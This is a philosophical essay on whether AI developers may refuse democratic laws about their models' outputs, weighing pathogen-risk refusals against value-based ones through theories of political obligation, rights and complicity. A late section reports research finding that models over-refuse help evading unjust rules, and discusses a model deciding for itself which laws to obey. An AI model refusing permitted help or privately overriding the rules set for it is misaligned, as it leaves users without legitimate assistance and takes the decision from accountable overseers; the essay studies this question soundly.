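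A law may also pose a danger that nobody considered before the vote. Legislators who forbid chatbots to withhold what a library may lend are probably thinking of novels and history books. A developer might later discover that its model can combine scattered scientific papers into working instructions for a more dangerous virus. The legislators could reply that their rule covers unforeseen cases too, since, as Viehoff notes, laws normally purport to take every relevant reason into account. But they would very likely want to hear about this danger. The developer should take its results to them, and it has a better case for refusing while they are considering the evidence than after they have rejected it.

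Someone might also argue that the vote is evidence about the danger. The Condorcet Jury Theorem, an eighteenth-century result in probability, shows when this would be true. If each of 101 voters independently has a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right over 99.9% of the time. An outvoted developer would then have good reason to doubt its own scientists. But if each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority of the 1,001 is almost certainly wrong.

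The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy gives reasons to doubt that large electorates meet the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, including ideological bias and votes that aren't independent of each other. The theorem may also imply too much, since an outvoted minority would have to change its beliefs as well as its conduct. Legislators voting on virology probably meet the conditions worse than most voters, because few of them have studied the subject and many will rely on the same advisers. Their vote could still be a good reason to comply, even if it is weak evidence that complying is safe.

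The developer can offer better evidence than someone who objects to an abortion law, because it can show its test results to a government laboratory and let people who distrust the company check them. No comparable test could show that a legislature is wrong about abortion. Sharing the results partly answers Christiano's worry about visibility, because others can see that the company has evidence beyond its own opinion. People may still dispute who is competent to judge the results, but they can agree that the results matter.

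Estlund's theory gives more support to the safety-based refusal. Epidemics are among his primary bads, and on his view democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to avoid such disasters. One reckless vote doesn't show that this tendency has disappeared, so the pathogen law probably still creates some duty to comply. But if a legislature repeatedly ignored such risks, the developer could argue that the legislature had lost its authority on the subject. Rawls counts not harming others as a natural duty, so on his theory the developer would have that duty as well as the duty to obey the law. The duty to obey is only pro tanto, so a great enough danger could outweigh it.

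### Philosophers who deny the duty

These arguments establish a difference between the two refusals only if there is a duty to obey. In *Obligation, political*, A. John Simmons (2019) describes sceptics who hold that all or most citizens, even of just states, have no political obligations. Simmons, himself a leading sceptic, argues that each of the proposed grounds for the duty fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects to consent theories on the ground that too few people have ever agreed to obey. David Hume had already compared citizens who supposedly consent by staying in their country to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who must obey the captain or leap into the sea.

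Simmons objects to Rawls that a duty to support just institutions doesn't tell people which ones to support. A developer in California might think Denmark's institutions are more just than California's. California claims jurisdiction over the developer, but it isn't obvious why that should matter morally. Robert Paul Wolff argued more sweepingly that people have a primary duty to govern themselves, which is incompatible with accepting anyone's right to command them, except perhaps in a direct democracy that passes every law unanimously. Michael Huemer treats scepticism about the duty to obey as second best to full anarchism.

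If the sceptics are right, the fact that a legislature passed a law does not by itself give a developer a moral reason to comply, and both refusals have to be judged on their merits. The vote would not oblige the company to promote the state's position on abortion if that position is wrong, or to supply the model's answers if they would help someone start an epidemic. It also would not make the value-based refusal weaker than the safety-based one. The two may still differ in what is at stake or in how easily the company can show that it is right, but a refusal to promote a plainly vile doctrine could be as well justified as a refusal to help an attacker.

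Scepticism about political obligation doesn't justify disobeying whenever one likes. Simmons thinks people can have strong reasons to support certain kinds of government and obey their laws even without political obligations. A state may also be morally justified in enforcing a law that people have no duty to obey, so it could be justified in fining a developer that did nothing wrong by refusing.

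Jason Brennan attacks Christiano's argument in *Judgments of Superiority*, a Bleeding Heart Libertarians extract from his book *Against Democracy*. He mainly disputes the idea that giving better-informed people more political power insults others, but his argument also bears on disobedience. Christiano had described disobeying a democratic law as, in effect, "treating myself like a god or the others like children". Brennan replies that he thinks his plumber is better at plumbing than he is, but not a better person. He also cites evidence that people mostly vote for what they take to be the national interest, so in his view ranking some people's judgement above others' doesn't mean favouring their interests.

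Brennan then imagines a surgeon in a shop when a customer starts choking. A bystander with no medical training says that they are equals and should toss a coin to decide who helps. The surgeon should obviously ignore him. Brennan's reply seems strong against the claim that ranking people's judgement is always disrespectful, but it helps the pathogen developer much more than the other developer. His examples of superior judgement include surgeons, pilots and plumbers, whose skill shows in their results. He thinks the point extends to moral and political judgement, but nobody can point to a record of correct answers about abortion as a surgeon can to surviving patients. A reader who agrees with him about surgeons could therefore still keep some of the asymmetry.

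### Replies to the sceptics

Wolff's argument has few defenders. If self-government ruled out all authority, it would seem to rule out promises and contracts as well, and Simmons himself calls the argument a failed attempt. Brennan's argument is a problem for Christiano but not for Viehoff, who thinks the wrong lies in using unequal power over common rules, not in showing contempt for other people's judgement. The surgeon and the bystander also haven't taken part in any vote. If the customers had agreed on a procedure for emergencies and the surgeon broke it, the case would be closer to a developer's refusal, though most people would probably still forgive him if he saved a life.

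Christiano's idea of a common world helps answer Simmons's question about why people should support their own state's institutions in particular. In a common world, nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's, so people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops. Christiano thinks modern states often fit this description because so much depends on their shared laws, courts and schools. On this view, California's law would matter to a developer there because the company and its neighbours have to live under the same rules, however good Denmark's law might be.

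*Authority Plurality and Anarchist Scepticism* argues that legitimate authority has several grounds, including distributive justice, and that conflicting reasons can override even obligations people have taken on voluntarily. This makes Simmons's method less decisive, because an argument that fails to show why everyone should obey every law might still show why some people should obey some laws.

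Raz holds a similar view. He thinks the law's authority varies with the person and the subject. One of his examples is an expert pharmacologist, who might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, although other people are. A developer with an excellent biosecurity team could make the same argument about rules on pathogens, but the team's expertise gives the company no special standing on abortion. Even an expert has reason to follow a rule whose benefits depend on everyone following it, such as which side of the road to drive on.

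### Companies and citizens

Some sceptical arguments about the duty to obey the law are weaker when applied to companies than to citizens. Hume's sleeping passenger is a poor model for a firm whose founders chose where to incorporate and whose managers chose where to sell. A firm can often withdraw a product from one market more easily than a person can leave a country. Its lawyers also know what it gains from the legal system, including limited liability and enforceable contracts.

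Simmons concedes that people may owe something in return if they knowingly accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme and think those benefits are worth the burdens. In H. L. A. Hart's version of the idea, people who have followed common rules have a right to expect the same from those who benefited. A developer's rivals could claim this right if they paid to comply with a mandate and the developer took their customers by refusing to comply. But a company that accepts limited liability hasn't obviously agreed to express whatever moral position a later legislature prescribes.

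Theories that base the duty to obey the law on membership of a political community have trouble explaining why foreigners should obey. Theories based on natural duties can cover anyone under a state's jurisdiction, perhaps including a foreign developer. Most theories of the duty were written about individuals, but the case against value-based refusals assumes that a democratic law binds a company as it binds a citizen. If it doesn't, the duty falls on the directors and employees who would carry out the refusal, and they wrong their fellow citizens only if they use the company to get around the vote.

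## When a law loses its authority by violating rights

Even philosophers who believe in a duty to obey democratic laws think the duty has limits. Viehoff uses "authority gaps" for laws that a state makes and enforces but that don't morally bind the people subject to them. Christiano bases the duty to obey on public equality, and he uses the same principle to identify these gaps.

### How an assembly loses authority over a law

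Christiano argues that an assembly that attacks basic rights destroys the basis of its own claim to obedience. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A democratic assembly has authority because it gives everyone an equal say and so treats them publicly as equals.
2. An equal say isn't enough. People also disagree about how to live, and they can see that others treat them as equals only if everyone has privacy and freedom of conscience, association and expression.
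3. When an assembly knowingly passes a law that violates the core of these rights, or of the right to vote, its decision no longer treats everyone publicly as equals.
4. The law therefore lacks the feature that gives democratic decisions their authority, and the vote creates no duty to obey it.

The words "knowingly" and "core" limit the argument, so a clumsy advertising rule that restricts some legitimate speech probably still has authority. Christiano adds an economic minimum to the list of requirements, but warns that public equality can't require much more, because more ambitious principles would be too controversial for everyone to recognise them as equal treatment.

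Within these limits, rights are very strong. Ten (2011) explains in *The Limits of Democratic Authority* that Christiano compares people's interests one pair at a time. So even if a million people would each slightly prefer never to hear a religious minority's opinions, their combined preferences don't outweigh one believer's freedom of conscience.

Only the offending law loses its authority. A developer that has no duty to obey a law that violates rights still has to obey other laws, including any that require it to report safety incidents. Christiano also allows that people may have practical reasons to obey the offending law, for instance if disobeying it would weaken the legal system as a whole.

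A developer is seldom the victim of such a law, so it matters whether the duty to obey disappears for everyone or only for the people whose rights the law violates. Ten quotes Christiano as saying that people without secure rights need not grant the assembly as extensive a right to rule as others do, which suggests that the others have a stronger duty to obey. Ten replies that a clear injustice should concern all citizens, since the assembly acts in the name of all of them. He seems right about violations of rights, because if the law has lost the basis of its authority, bystanders have no duty to obey it either.

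### Undercut or outweighed

Christiano says that a violation of rights undercuts a law's authority rather than outweighing it. Promises show the difference. Brettschneider (2011), in *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority*, imagines someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee but stops on the way to help an accident victim. Helping is clearly right, but the promise still counts for something, and the person should apologise or meet the friend later. By contrast, van der Vossen (2021), in *Consent to Unjust Institutions*, describes a bank robber, Andy, who promises his accomplice Ben half the loot and then keeps it all. Ben never had a claim to the money, so Andy has nothing to weigh against the bank's claim before returning it.

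Christiano thinks a law that violates core rights has no authority, like the promise to Ben. Brettschneider agrees with Christiano that democracy and rights rest on shared values, and that courts should sometimes strike down laws that betray those values. But he thinks such a law keeps some authority because a democratic assembly passed it, and that a stronger duty outweighs this authority, as with the promise of coffee.

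He supports this with the example of people who broke segregation laws. Rawls and Martin Luther King both thought they should accept their punishment, and Brettschneider thinks accepting it shows some fidelity to the particular law they broke. He also points to *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on burning the American flag. In his view, the court was right, but it would have been better if the Texas legislature had never passed the ban, so democracy lost something when judges had to step in. His most general objection is that if a bad result can remove a law's authority, that authority seems to have depended on results. Democracy would then be valuable only as a means to good laws, a view both he and Christiano reject.

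Christiano answers that something can be valuable in itself but only under certain conditions. Pleasure may be like this, if a sadist's pleasure has no value. He agrees that it is worse for a court to protect a right than for the assembly to do so, but he says the loss is the good decision the assembly failed to make, since nothing in its bad decision was worth keeping. He also thinks that people accept punishment to show good faith and respect for law in general, and points out that the segregation laws had weak democratic credentials.

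He offers a counterexample to balancing. Suppose a legislature forbids one innocent citizen to vote in an election or two. If every democratic decision carries weight, this one should sometimes win, because a single missing vote matters so little. But almost nobody thinks the ban should stand. This is a good objection to a theory that counts only the lost votes. Brettschneider could reply that the wrong lies mostly in singling out a citizen as someone who doesn't count, which is serious even if the election result is the same. Balancing would then give the right answer here, and the two theories would agree in most clear cases about whether to disobey.

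They still differ on what a developer owes after it refuses. If the law keeps some authority, the developer should refuse openly and pay the fine, partly out of respect for that particular law. If the law has no authority, the developer may still have reason to refuse openly, but only to show good faith or support the legal system.

They also disagree about unclear cases. Brettschneider's example is an economic policy where reasonable people disagree about whether it gives everyone a decent minimum. He thinks a court should sometimes leave such a policy alone even if it does violate a right. A company has less standing than a court to overrule a legislature, so on his view it should be at least as reluctant. Christiano thinks judicial review is legitimate if judges reliably strike down laws that violate public equality and reliably uphold the others. A company that finds a rights violation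 in every rule that costs it money would fail the second part of that standard.

### Grave injustices that leave the vote intact

Ten objects that Christiano's limit is too narrow. Christiano accepts that a democracy can wrong a persistent minority, a group that has equal votes and full liberal rights but hardly ever gets its way. His clearest examples are indigenous peoples in some societies. For such groups he adds a minimum standard for outcomes, so a law's authority depends partly on whether the group's interests stay above some threshold. Ten sees no reason to limit this standard to persistent minorities. A legislature might treat migrants very unjustly, or pass cruel prison sentences because voters believe myths about crime, and the people affected may end up worse off than a persistent minority.

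Christiano replies that a group that always loses has no real means of affecting the law, so its equal vote doesn't give it an equal say. That explains why persistent minorities are a special case. He accepts that, for other groups, a law keeps its authority despite even a major injustice, as long as the injustice doesn't amount to public inequality. This may be right about prisoners who could vote before their conviction and whose sentences are merely too long. Migrants are a harder case for him, since many have no vote in the country that decides their fate.

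Christiano also recognizes limits on the duty to obey that don't come from public equality itself. These come from other moral principles, and they count against the reason to obey without undercutting it. Suppose a law orders a model that advises judges to recommend sentences far longer than anybody can defend. The law might keep its authority, but the developer could still argue that the prisoners' suffering outweighs the reason to obey. This argument is harder to make, because the developer has to show how great the injustice is, not just what kind it is.

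### A justice limit inside the obligation

Van der Vossen argues that the obligation to obey is itself limited. On a consent theory, a state has authority because its subjects have given it a right to direct them. But people can't give away a right they don't have, and nobody has a right to commit injustice. So however sweeping their consent, they can't give the state a right to their obedience when it orders injustice. If I join a fire brigade that also films its members kicking cats, I have to obey orders to fight fires, but I have no duty to kick a cat, even if I knew about the films when I joined.

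Van der Vossen argues that laws can give content-independent reasons even if they lose their authority when they violate rights. Promises also give reasons of this kind, and those reasons have limits. If I promise to help you repair your car, I have to pass you a wrench because I promised, but I don't have to buy you an expensive part.

A stronger objection is that people need authorities precisely because they disagree about justice, and an army whose soldiers obeyed only orders they thought just would not function. Van der Vossen notes that even armies recognise a limit. Canada's code of conduct excuses a soldier from an order that "shocks the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person". For less extreme orders, he says his own limit concerns only acts that are unjust all things considered, including the need for cooperation.

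This qualification makes the view more plausible but less useful to a developer making a value-based refusal. Without it, a developer that was right about abortion could say that the legislature never had the power to order otherwise. The qualification requires the developer to also consider what happens to a society in which companies obey laws on moral questions only when they agree with them, and this restores much of the case for obeying.

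The argument applies only to theories in which subjects hand their rights to the state, and Christiano's theory isn't one of them. But it does fit a vendor that signs a government contract, because the vendor has actually consented. If the contract required the vendor's model to help officials harass their critics, signing it wouldn't oblige the vendor to comply with that term, though the vendor would still owe the rest of what it had promised.

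### Four invented laws

Suppose an elected legislature, following the proper procedure, passes a law requiring AI models to help the police identify who wrote anonymous posts criticising the government. Developers would normally train their models to refuse such requests, so the law is a removal mandate, meaning that it requires developers to remove that refusal. It violates freedom of expression, association and privacy, and it deters people from joining the debate that elections depend on. On Christiano's theory, these violations undercut the law's authority, so the developer has no duty to comply. Van der Vossen would agree, because nobody has a right to hunt down peaceful critics and so nobody could pass such a right to the state. Brettschneider would say that the developer has a duty to comply but that the violations outweigh it, and would probably expect the developer to accept punishment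 for refusing.

Christiano speaks of violations that are publicly clear, which raises a difficulty if the government keeps the law secret. Mladenović explains that Christiano's publicity requirement is weak. It requires only that people be able in principle to see that others treat them as equals, whether or not they actually notice. Critics who learned how the police were using the model would see that they were not being treated as equals, so a secret law still seems to lose its authority. A law requiring the model to help trace the author of a bomb threat under a court warrant would involve the same technical work, but it would keep its authority because it would leave the core of everyone's rights alone.

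The next law requires models to describe one ethnic minority as inferior whenever a user asks about it. This case is harder than it looks, because Christiano says that public equality covers only democratic rights, liberal rights and an economic minimum, and a legislature could insult people through a chatbot without removing any of these. But he also says that a law loses its authority when it clearly undermines public equality, and an official statement that some citizens are worth less than others clearly does that. According to Mladenović, Christiano's theory of equality starts from the claim that all people have the same moral status, even though their abilities differ. The legislature tells the minority to respect the vote because it treated them as equals, but the law it passed denies that they are equals. So the law probably loses its authority.

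Somebody who reads Christiano's list of rights strictly could say that the law keeps its authority but the insult outweighs it, roughly as Brettschneider would. But if dozens of chatbots repeat the insult, each developer might decide that its own contribution is too small to outweigh the duty to obey. Van der Vossen makes this objection to balancing with the example of a tax of one dollar per person that goes straight into the president's pocket. Each taxpayer does very little wrong by paying, so balancing seems to require each of them to pay, even though together they fund serious corruption.

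Another law requires models to praise the ruling party in the weeks before an election. Everyone can still vote, and the parties count the votes honestly. But Ten points out that an elected government could control how people form their beliefs between elections, making it unlikely to lose even a free election. If most voters get their political information from chatbots, a law like this denies them an equal say even though their votes count equally, and Christiano should count it as a violation of the core of democratic rights. If chatbots are a minor source and the newspapers are free, the law does less damage and less clearly violates that core. It would still be a bad law, but to justify refusing it, the developer might have to argue that the harm to the election outweighs the duty to obey.

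Brettschneider might defer to the legislature if reasonable people could disagree about the law's effect on the election. They would find it harder to disagree about its purpose, since the law praises the party that passed it. The law is more likely to have authority under Estlund's theory than under Christiano's, because the democratic procedure may have been working well when it produced the law. The damage would come later, when badly informed voters chose the next legislature. On Estlund's view, the law might bind the developer at first but reduce the authority of later laws.

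The last law requires models that advise on public housing to favour one contested view of fairness by giving priority to the poorest applicants over those who have waited longest. A developer might think this deeply unfair to people who have waited for years. Christiano would say that the law still has authority. A review of his book *The Constitution of Equality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes rights and the economic minimum as limits within which laws may be unjust and still bind people. The housing rule falls within those limits, and democratic politics consists largely of passing laws based on views of fairness that others reject.

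Brettschneider would agree with Christiano in this case, since he thinks legislatures deserve deference where people reasonably disagree. Ten might ask whether the rule pushes some vulnerable group below a tolerable minimum, such as disabled people who aren't quite poor enough to qualify. Van der Vossen would release the developer from the duty to obey if the rule were unjust all things considered, but the value of having one common rule for a scarce resource makes this hard to show. A sceptic about political obligation would deny that the developer ever had such a duty. None of them treats the developer's dislike of the rule as a reason in itself to disobey it.

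### A wrong to someone, not a disagreement

Rights can therefore justify refusing some value mandates. The laws about the minority and the ruling party both tell a model which values to express, and a developer has a good case for disobeying them because they violate the rights of the minority and of the voters. The developer's own opinions don't affect this argument, so even a racist developer that fully agreed with the first law would have no duty to obey it. A developer might also object to saying such things itself, but that is a claim about its own freedom of speech and needs a separate argument.

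The law about dissidents is a removal mandate, and the same argument justifies refusing it. The critics' rights are a firmer ground for refusal than safety, because although the police might imprison the people the model identifies, the lawmakers would probably see prison as a fair punishment. The rights limit therefore doesn't match the distinction between safety and values, and it can't on its own show that one type of refusal is better than the other.

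It also leaves out some dangerous laws. The pathogen law doesn't silence anybody, take away anyone's vote or rank some citizens below others. If it exposes everyone to the same small risk, it seems to treat them as equals, even if it perhaps treats them all badly. A developer that refuses to obey it because people might die can't use Christiano's argument about rights and has to rely on the size and likelihood of the harm.

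### What a well-aligned model should do with an unjust law

Researchers have recently begun asking a similar question about the models themselves. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, propose designing AI systems to follow the law, partly because legislatures have a public legitimacy that companies lack. They treat the law as a minimum, not a complete guide to conduct. They acknowledge the objection that some laws are terrible, and answer that a robustly aligned system would clearly not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination.

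Most people would accept that answer, and Christiano's theory explains it well, since all of these laws publicly deny that some people are equals. But it settles little about milder injustice. Kolt and colleagues ask what a system should do about a tax law that harms most of the population, or one that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it by voting, and they leave both questions open. The second is close to the dispute between Ten and Christiano about persistent minorities, and a designer would have to take a side in it. They also warn that a system that chooses which laws to follow could make the law less certain and less equal, and might eventually erode the rule of law. They mention aligning systems with international human rights as one response. That would help with the dissidents, because rights to privacy and expression are well established, but it probably wouldn't help with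 the housing rule.

*Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI systems should follow, takes a more limited approach. It treats the rule of law mainly as a list of things an AI system shouldn't do, such as fabricating evidence or helping with bribes, and doesn't require the system to carry out every lawful request. It handles unjust statutes separately. It also observes that most lawbreaking is self-interested conduct that shifts burdens onto other people, rather than civil disobedience. This caution applies to companies too, since a developer that breaks a law in the name of its users' rights may also be saving money.

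Language models may currently defer too much to bad rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that they refuse to help users evade rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. One language model helped write the test cases and another judged the answers, with human review, so it would be useful to repeat the test with rules that real people have tried to get around. If the result holds up, a developer that publicly refuses an unjust mandate may still be selling a model that won't help its users evade one.

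The developer's decision also differs from the model's in a way that matters for public equality. A company can announce its refusal, give its reasons and let a court or the voters respond. A model that decided for itself which laws deserved obedience would do so separately in a very large number of private conversations, leaving the public no single decision to challenge.

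## When a law would enable serious harm

A developer that refuses to obey the pathogen law needs an argument that doesn't depend on violated rights. It could argue that the people at risk had no vote, that no later majority could undo the damage, or that its duty not to help kill people is stronger than its duty to obey. A developer that makes the last argument accepts that the law has authority and claims only that the duty not to help kill outweighs it. The first two arguments are meant to show that the law lacked full authority to begin with, and they succeed only in part.

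### People who had no vote

Epidemics cross borders. Suppose a country with 4% of the world's population passes the pathogen law, and an attack sets off an epidemic that spreads evenly around the world. About 96 of every 100 people who die will be foreigners. The developer could argue as follows:

1. A vote settles what people may do to one another because each of them had an equal say in it.
2. The pathogen law exposes foreigners to a risk of death, and they had no say in it.
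3. So the vote doesn't settle whether anyone may expose them to that risk.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that everyone whom a possible decision would probably affect should have a vote. He rejects the view that history or territory fixes who belongs to a people and that democracy is only about how that people governs itself. On that view, he argues, a community where one person in a thousand could vote would be as democratic as one where every adult could. Notes from 2021 on his 2007 paper, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, give the example of a fishing quota, which binds only a country's own fishermen but affects all other fishermen too. In the more recent *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin adds that living close together used to be a good sign that people affected each other's lives, but no longer is.

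This principle is too broad. Goodin accepts that it leads to a single worldwide electorate voting on everything. If a law lacked authority whenever an affected foreigner had no vote, almost all laws would lack authority, including the safety laws that the developer approves of. The principle would also help the company that refuses to call the state's position on abortion correct, since people abroad may use the same model.

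The developer therefore needs a narrower principle, perhaps that a vote can't authorise exposing outsiders to serious harm. Goodin argues that a narrow version can't be used to choose an electorate, because nobody knows whom a decision actually affects until the electorate has made it. But the developer is judging a law that the legislature has already passed, so anyone can ask whom it endangers.

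Some people would still deny that foreigners' safety affects the law's authority. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, examine a rival principle that gives a vote to everyone subject to a law. A foreigner who catches the virus isn't subject to the pathogen law, so under this principle they can object to the danger but not to being denied a vote. Goodin and Arrhenius conclude that even the best version of the principle has serious difficulties and needs the wider principle to supplement it.

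Even if the developer's narrower principle is right, it removes only part of the law's authority. If a sailing club votes to dump its waste on the next village's beach, a member can't justify the dumping to the villagers by citing the vote, but he may still owe the other members something because he agreed to abide by the club's decisions. Similarly, the vote for the pathogen law doesn't reduce what the developer owes to foreigners, but the developer still has some duty to its fellow citizens, and the foreigners' safety counts in full against that duty.

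According to the notes on Goodin's 2007 paper, he considers two alternatives to a worldwide vote: limiting what an electorate may decide and compensating outsiders under international law. Compensation could work well for a fishing quota. It can't make amends to people who died in an epidemic, although it could help their families, so limiting the state's power seems the better remedy for this kind of risk.

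Future people have even less of a say. Goodin calls them "ontologically disenfranchised", because people who don't exist yet can't vote. He suggests that guardians can sometimes represent them, as parents do for young children, if the guardians know what is in their interest and will act on it even when their own interests differ. Considering future people adds little to the argument about foreigners if the attack would happen in the next few years, because most of the potential victims are already alive. It matters more if the damage could last for generations or end humanity.

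An AI company may not reliably protect any of these people. It may know more than the legislature about what its model can do, but it also wants to sell the model. Foreigners and future people didn't choose the company's directors, just as they didn't choose the legislature. A developer that cites their safety as a reason to refuse a law should be able to show that it also protected them when it decided what to build and release.

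### Harm that no later majority can undo

People who lose a vote can usually campaign to reverse it, which is part of the reason for complying in the meantime. A later legislature could repeal the law on how models discuss abortion, and developers could retrain the models. That would undo most of the policy, though some people may already have made decisions because of what a model told them. Repealing the pathogen law wouldn't bring back anyone who died in an epidemic or remove instructions that users had already copied.

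However, a law can bind even if it causes irreversible harm. Raising the speed limit leads to deaths that no later vote can undo, and the new limit still binds. Irreversibility can undercut a law's authority only when the harm would destroy people's ability to govern themselves. On Christiano's theory, a majority has no authority to cancel the next election. A law likely to make the government collapse would be similar, because the next voters would have no say either.

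The pathogen law probably isn't like that. It carries a small chance of disaster, but democracies have fought wars that might have ended them and still kept the authority to decide on war. Most democracies would also survive an attack that killed 100,000 people. The irreversibility of such an attack makes the harm worse, but it doesn't remove the law's authority.

The risk of serious harm can justify a temporary refusal better than a permanent one. A developer can withhold the answers a law requires while legislators spend six months studying new test results, and supply them later, but it can't take back help it has already given an attacker. However, if the answers would speed up work on a vaccine, some people may die during the delay. The developer has a good reason to wait only if it expects useful evidence soon and the benefits of the law can be postponed without great loss.

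Goodin mentions that democracies have reason to require more than a simple majority for big decisions, such as amending a constitution. Decisions that risk irreversible harm might reasonably require one too. But that is an argument for changing the voting rule beforehand, and it doesn't entitle a developer that lost by a simple majority to decide afterwards that the other side needed two-thirds.

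### Contributing to someone else's attack

A developer can also accept that the law binds it and refuse to comply anyway. Like Rawls's soldier, it could claim that another duty, here the duty not to contribute to mass killing, outweighs its duty to obey. The law would still have authority, so the developer should follow any parts it safely can.

Unlike the soldier, the developer wouldn't do the killing itself, so it has to show that helping the attacker counts as contributing to the harm.

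Philosophers have studied this problem with simpler cases. *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard, 2019), a response to their book, discusses three cases in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures Bill. In Push, Sue pushes the cart. In Stay Back, the cart is already rolling and Sue doesn't put a rock in its way. In Remove, a rock would have stopped the cart, but Sue takes it away.

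Everyone agrees that Sue harms Bill in Push and merely allows the harm in Stay Back, but people disagree about Remove. They are much more inclined to say she did harm in Remove if she knew Bill would be badly hurt and she could easily have left the rock alone. Barry and Øverland call cases like Remove "enabling" and place them between doing and allowing harm. They think people should give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it.

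A filter that blocks pathogen questions seems like a barrier against harm, and an order to switch it off seems like an order to remove that barrier. Not everyone would agree that removing it contributes to harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that for Philippa Foot, removing a barrier is one way of merely allowing harm. Jeff McMahan thinks that someone who removes a barrier merely allows the harm only if they provided the barrier themselves and it either needs their continued effort or hasn't yet started to work.

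Under McMahan's test, switching off the filter would probably count as allowing harm, because the developer provided it and has to keep running it. Training a refusal out of the weights would count as doing harm, because the refusal already works and needs no further effort. The choice between two engineering methods seems unlikely to matter this much morally.

The test seems to fit this case badly because its typical example is a rescuer, such as a firefighter who takes away his own safety net. The firefighter didn't start the fire, but the developer built both the filter and the model. The developer is more like the owner of a dangerous dog who takes down his own fence, and who isn't excused just because the fence was his.

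Unlike the rock in Remove, the model also gives the user something, because it writes instructions once the filter is gone. This is more like selling weapons, which Barry (2019) uses as an example of enabling in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*. He says that a country that sells arms to a dictator who terrorises his people contributes to the harm, and that knowingly providing the means is "a particularly problematic way of contributing". On this view, a developer that expects attackers to use its model's answers contributes to the attack even if it hopes they won't.

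People may also have come to depend on the restriction. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly because people sometimes reasonably expect a barrier to stay in place. If health agencies had made plans assuming that the leading models refused pathogen questions, removing the refusals without warning would be worse than never having added them.

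The law about herbal tonics and insulin is closer to Push. The patient who believes the model's false advice does nothing wrong, and the advice leads to the death without an attacker's involvement. So a value mandate can involve the developer in harm more directly than a removal mandate does, even though the removal mandate might lead to far more deaths.

### What the user's choice changes

The attacker is mainly responsible because they chose freely to attack, but others can share responsibility. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a secondary causal contribution to someone else's wrong. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) says that its degree depends on how close, reversible and frequent the contribution was. A review of their book, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, also mentions how essential and central it was. By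 these measures, a model that fixes the one mistake an attacker couldn't contributes far more than one that explains what a virus is.

Lepora and Goodin also distinguish complicity from blame. Blame depends on whether the person acted voluntarily and knew what they were doing. Helpers can deserve blame even if they don't share the wrongdoer's aim, according to the notes *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*. The notes *What is complicity?* give the example of a bank teller who hands over money under threat and is complicit in the robbery but not blameworthy.

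A developer that complied because the law forced it to would have, at best, a partial version of the teller's excuse. A fine is a much weaker threat than a gun, and the company can usually withdraw the model instead. The teller's excuse also protects her from blame after the robbery, whereas the developer is asking beforehand whether it should supply the help.

Tort law, under which people sue for injuries, treats a later wrongdoer in a similar way. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the Restatement, an influential American summary of the law, under which someone else's intervening act doesn't clear the original actor of liability if that act falls within the scope of the risk the original actor created. The paper suggests that a user's malicious prompt can sometimes break the chain of causation, but that a developer who negligently made an easily exploited tool might still share liability.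 A court would presumably be more lenient with a developer that had acted under a statute.

Ordinary people seem to agree that developers help cause the harm done with their systems. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held the developer causally responsible even when a user and an AI system had also played a part. They judged a developer that ignored its safety tests for profit much like one that never ran any. They also rated the user, but not the AI, as less responsible when the story included a developer. The companies in these stories were careless or greedy, so participants might be more lenient towards one that was following a legal order.

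*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a much broader theory, Luciano Floridi's distributed moral responsibility, which by default assigns full responsibility to everyone causally relevant to an outcome, whether or not they intended it. Taken alone, this would make the attacker's electricity supplier responsible. The paper also asks whether a tool's makers could reasonably foresee the harm and had the power to prevent it. A developer that has tested its model on pathogen questions may well foresee the danger, and unlike the electricity supplier it can withhold the particular help that matters, although the mandate makes doing so illegal.

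### Counting expected deaths

Enabling an attack can be a serious wrong, but how serious depends partly on how likely the attack is and how much the developer's help adds. One way to account for likelihood is to multiply the number of deaths the attack would cause by its probability. This gives the expected deaths, which is the average number of deaths if the same situation occurred a great many times.

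The numbers in this example are invented. The yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people is 1 in 10,000 without the pathogen law and 3 in 10,000 with it. If one developer refuses to comply while its rivals obey, the rivals' models still supply 90% of the same help.

| | Yearly chance of an attack | Expected deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No law | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Every developer obeys | 3 in 10,000 | 30 |
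| One developer refuses | 2.8 in 10,000 | 28 |

The law is expected to cause 20 deaths a year, but one developer's refusal prevents only 2 of them. A developer can't claim to save 20 lives a year unless its refusal leads the other developers to refuse too, or attackers can't use the other developers' models.

The same fact also reduces the harm refusal does to honest users. Suppose the law would save 15 lives a year by speeding up vaccine research. If every developer refused, that would prevent 20 expected deaths and lose 15 lives, a net gain of 5. If only one refused and its rivals supplied 90% of the help to researchers too, that would prevent 2 deaths and lose 1.5 lives, a net gain of half a life. But the damage from a large company openly breaking the law doesn't shrink by 90%, so the small gain may no longer be worth it.

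The fact that someone else would have caused the same harm doesn't completely excuse a developer. The Stanford Encyclopedia retells Frances Howard-Snyder's example of Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same, but Franz still killed the victim. Barry makes a similar point with ten people who each put waste into a river and together poison a woman called Sally, when any five loads would have been enough to kill her. No one person made a difference to whether she died, but each is still responsible.

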